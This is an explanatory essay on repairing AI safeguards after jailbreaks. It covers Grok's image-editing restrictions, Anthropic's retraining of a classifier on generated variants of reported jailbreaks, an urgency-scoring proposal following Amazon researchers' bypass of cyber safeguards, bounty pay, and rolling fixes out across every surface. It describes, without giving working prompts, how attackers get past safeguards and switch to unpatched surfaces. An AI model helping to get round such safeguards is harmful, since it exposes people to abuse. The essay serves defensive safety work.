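In January 2026, the social network X restricted image editing with Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Press reports at the time found that people could still make such images with other Grok products, including the separate app and website.

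Journalists' spot checks can show that a restriction is incomplete, but not how often it fails. The case still illustrates a common mistake in repairs. Public criticism focused on X because the images appeared there, but a restriction there could make the problem less visible without making the images much harder to produce, because someone could make an image in the app and post it anywhere.

A fix in the image model or in a filter that every product shares would have been more likely to cover them all. The developer would still need to confirm that it did by sending the same edit request, with a consenting adult's photograph, through each product from both free and paid accounts.

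### From a reported jailbreak to a repaired classifier

The matrix helps locate the fault. If one kind of attack succeeds on every surface, the classifier needs retraining. If many kinds succeed on only one surface, the classifier there is probably missing, outdated or badly connected, and a better classifier won't help until engineers fix the problem.

For attacks that succeed on every surface, Anthropic tested a fast way to retrain the classifier. A language model writes many variations of a reported jailbreak, and developers train the classifier on them so that it learns the technique instead of one wording. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. Training on variations of attacks from the first half reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%.

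Dividing the prompts by date was a good choice because it imitates the real task of using past attacks to stop future ones. But the later attackers were working against the old classifier. Attackers facing the retrained one would change their methods, so the improvement in practice would probably be smaller. Anthropic expects that some new kinds of attack will need entirely different defenses, which could take weeks or months to build.

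The retraining also made the classifier block more harmless content. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this. A developer in a hurry may accept the extra false alarms for a week, but it should measure them and set a date for correcting them.

Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one or two hours. Deploying it could add days, so the slowest part of a rapid repair may be getting it onto every surface, particularly those that other companies run.

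### Deciding how urgent a repair is

Some jailbreaks don't need an emergency response. After Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

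By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. Several weaker models found the same software flaws, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The US government's export controls had put the company under pressure to fix the problem, so its response is weak evidence of how it would treat a similar finding without that pressure.

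The criteria are sensible, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores. Outside scoring would make the framework, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, more credible. The proposal also doesn't account for which surfaces a jailbreak works on. A moderate jailbreak on a surface without logs can be more urgent than a more severe one on the API, where the developer can watch for it and suspend the accounts that use it.

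Developers also need people to report what they find. In 2025, Anthropic's bounty paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or about $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. If criminals pay more, some finders will sell to them instead, so Anthropic planned to watch black markets for signs that its rewards were too low. It also said that jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures count as legitimate vulnerabilities. This matters for comparing surfaces because a skilled outsider may find an unguarded channel before the developer's own tests do.

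### Confirming the repair on every surface

To confirm Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the Amazon technique on another surface, a tester needs to try about 300 variations of the attack and find that every one is blocked. The developer should not have used these variations in training, because the classifier may have simply memorized the examples it was trained on. The tester also sends harmless coding requests, since a surface can pass the attack test by blocking too much.

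A repair protects against attackers who can switch surfaces only once every surface has it. Suppose the app and the API get a new classifier on the first day, one cloud platform on the third and another on the tenth. Anyone who can open an account on the second cloud platform can exploit the weakness until the tenth day. Until a surface gets the repair, the developer can offer a weaker model there or suspend access to the affected model.

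Announcing a repair too early adds to this risk, because attackers can learn from a public description of the fix which technique to try on the surfaces that don't have it yet. The developer should warn its partners privately and publish the details only after every surface has passed, unless customers need the information sooner to protect themselves.

After the repair, the developer adds the attack to the regular test set so that a later update can't bring the weakness back unnoticed. It keeps the old set for comparison, because adding harder prompts lowers the block rate even if the safeguards haven't changed. It also searches whatever logs it has for earlier uses of the technique, starting with the surfaces it fixed last.
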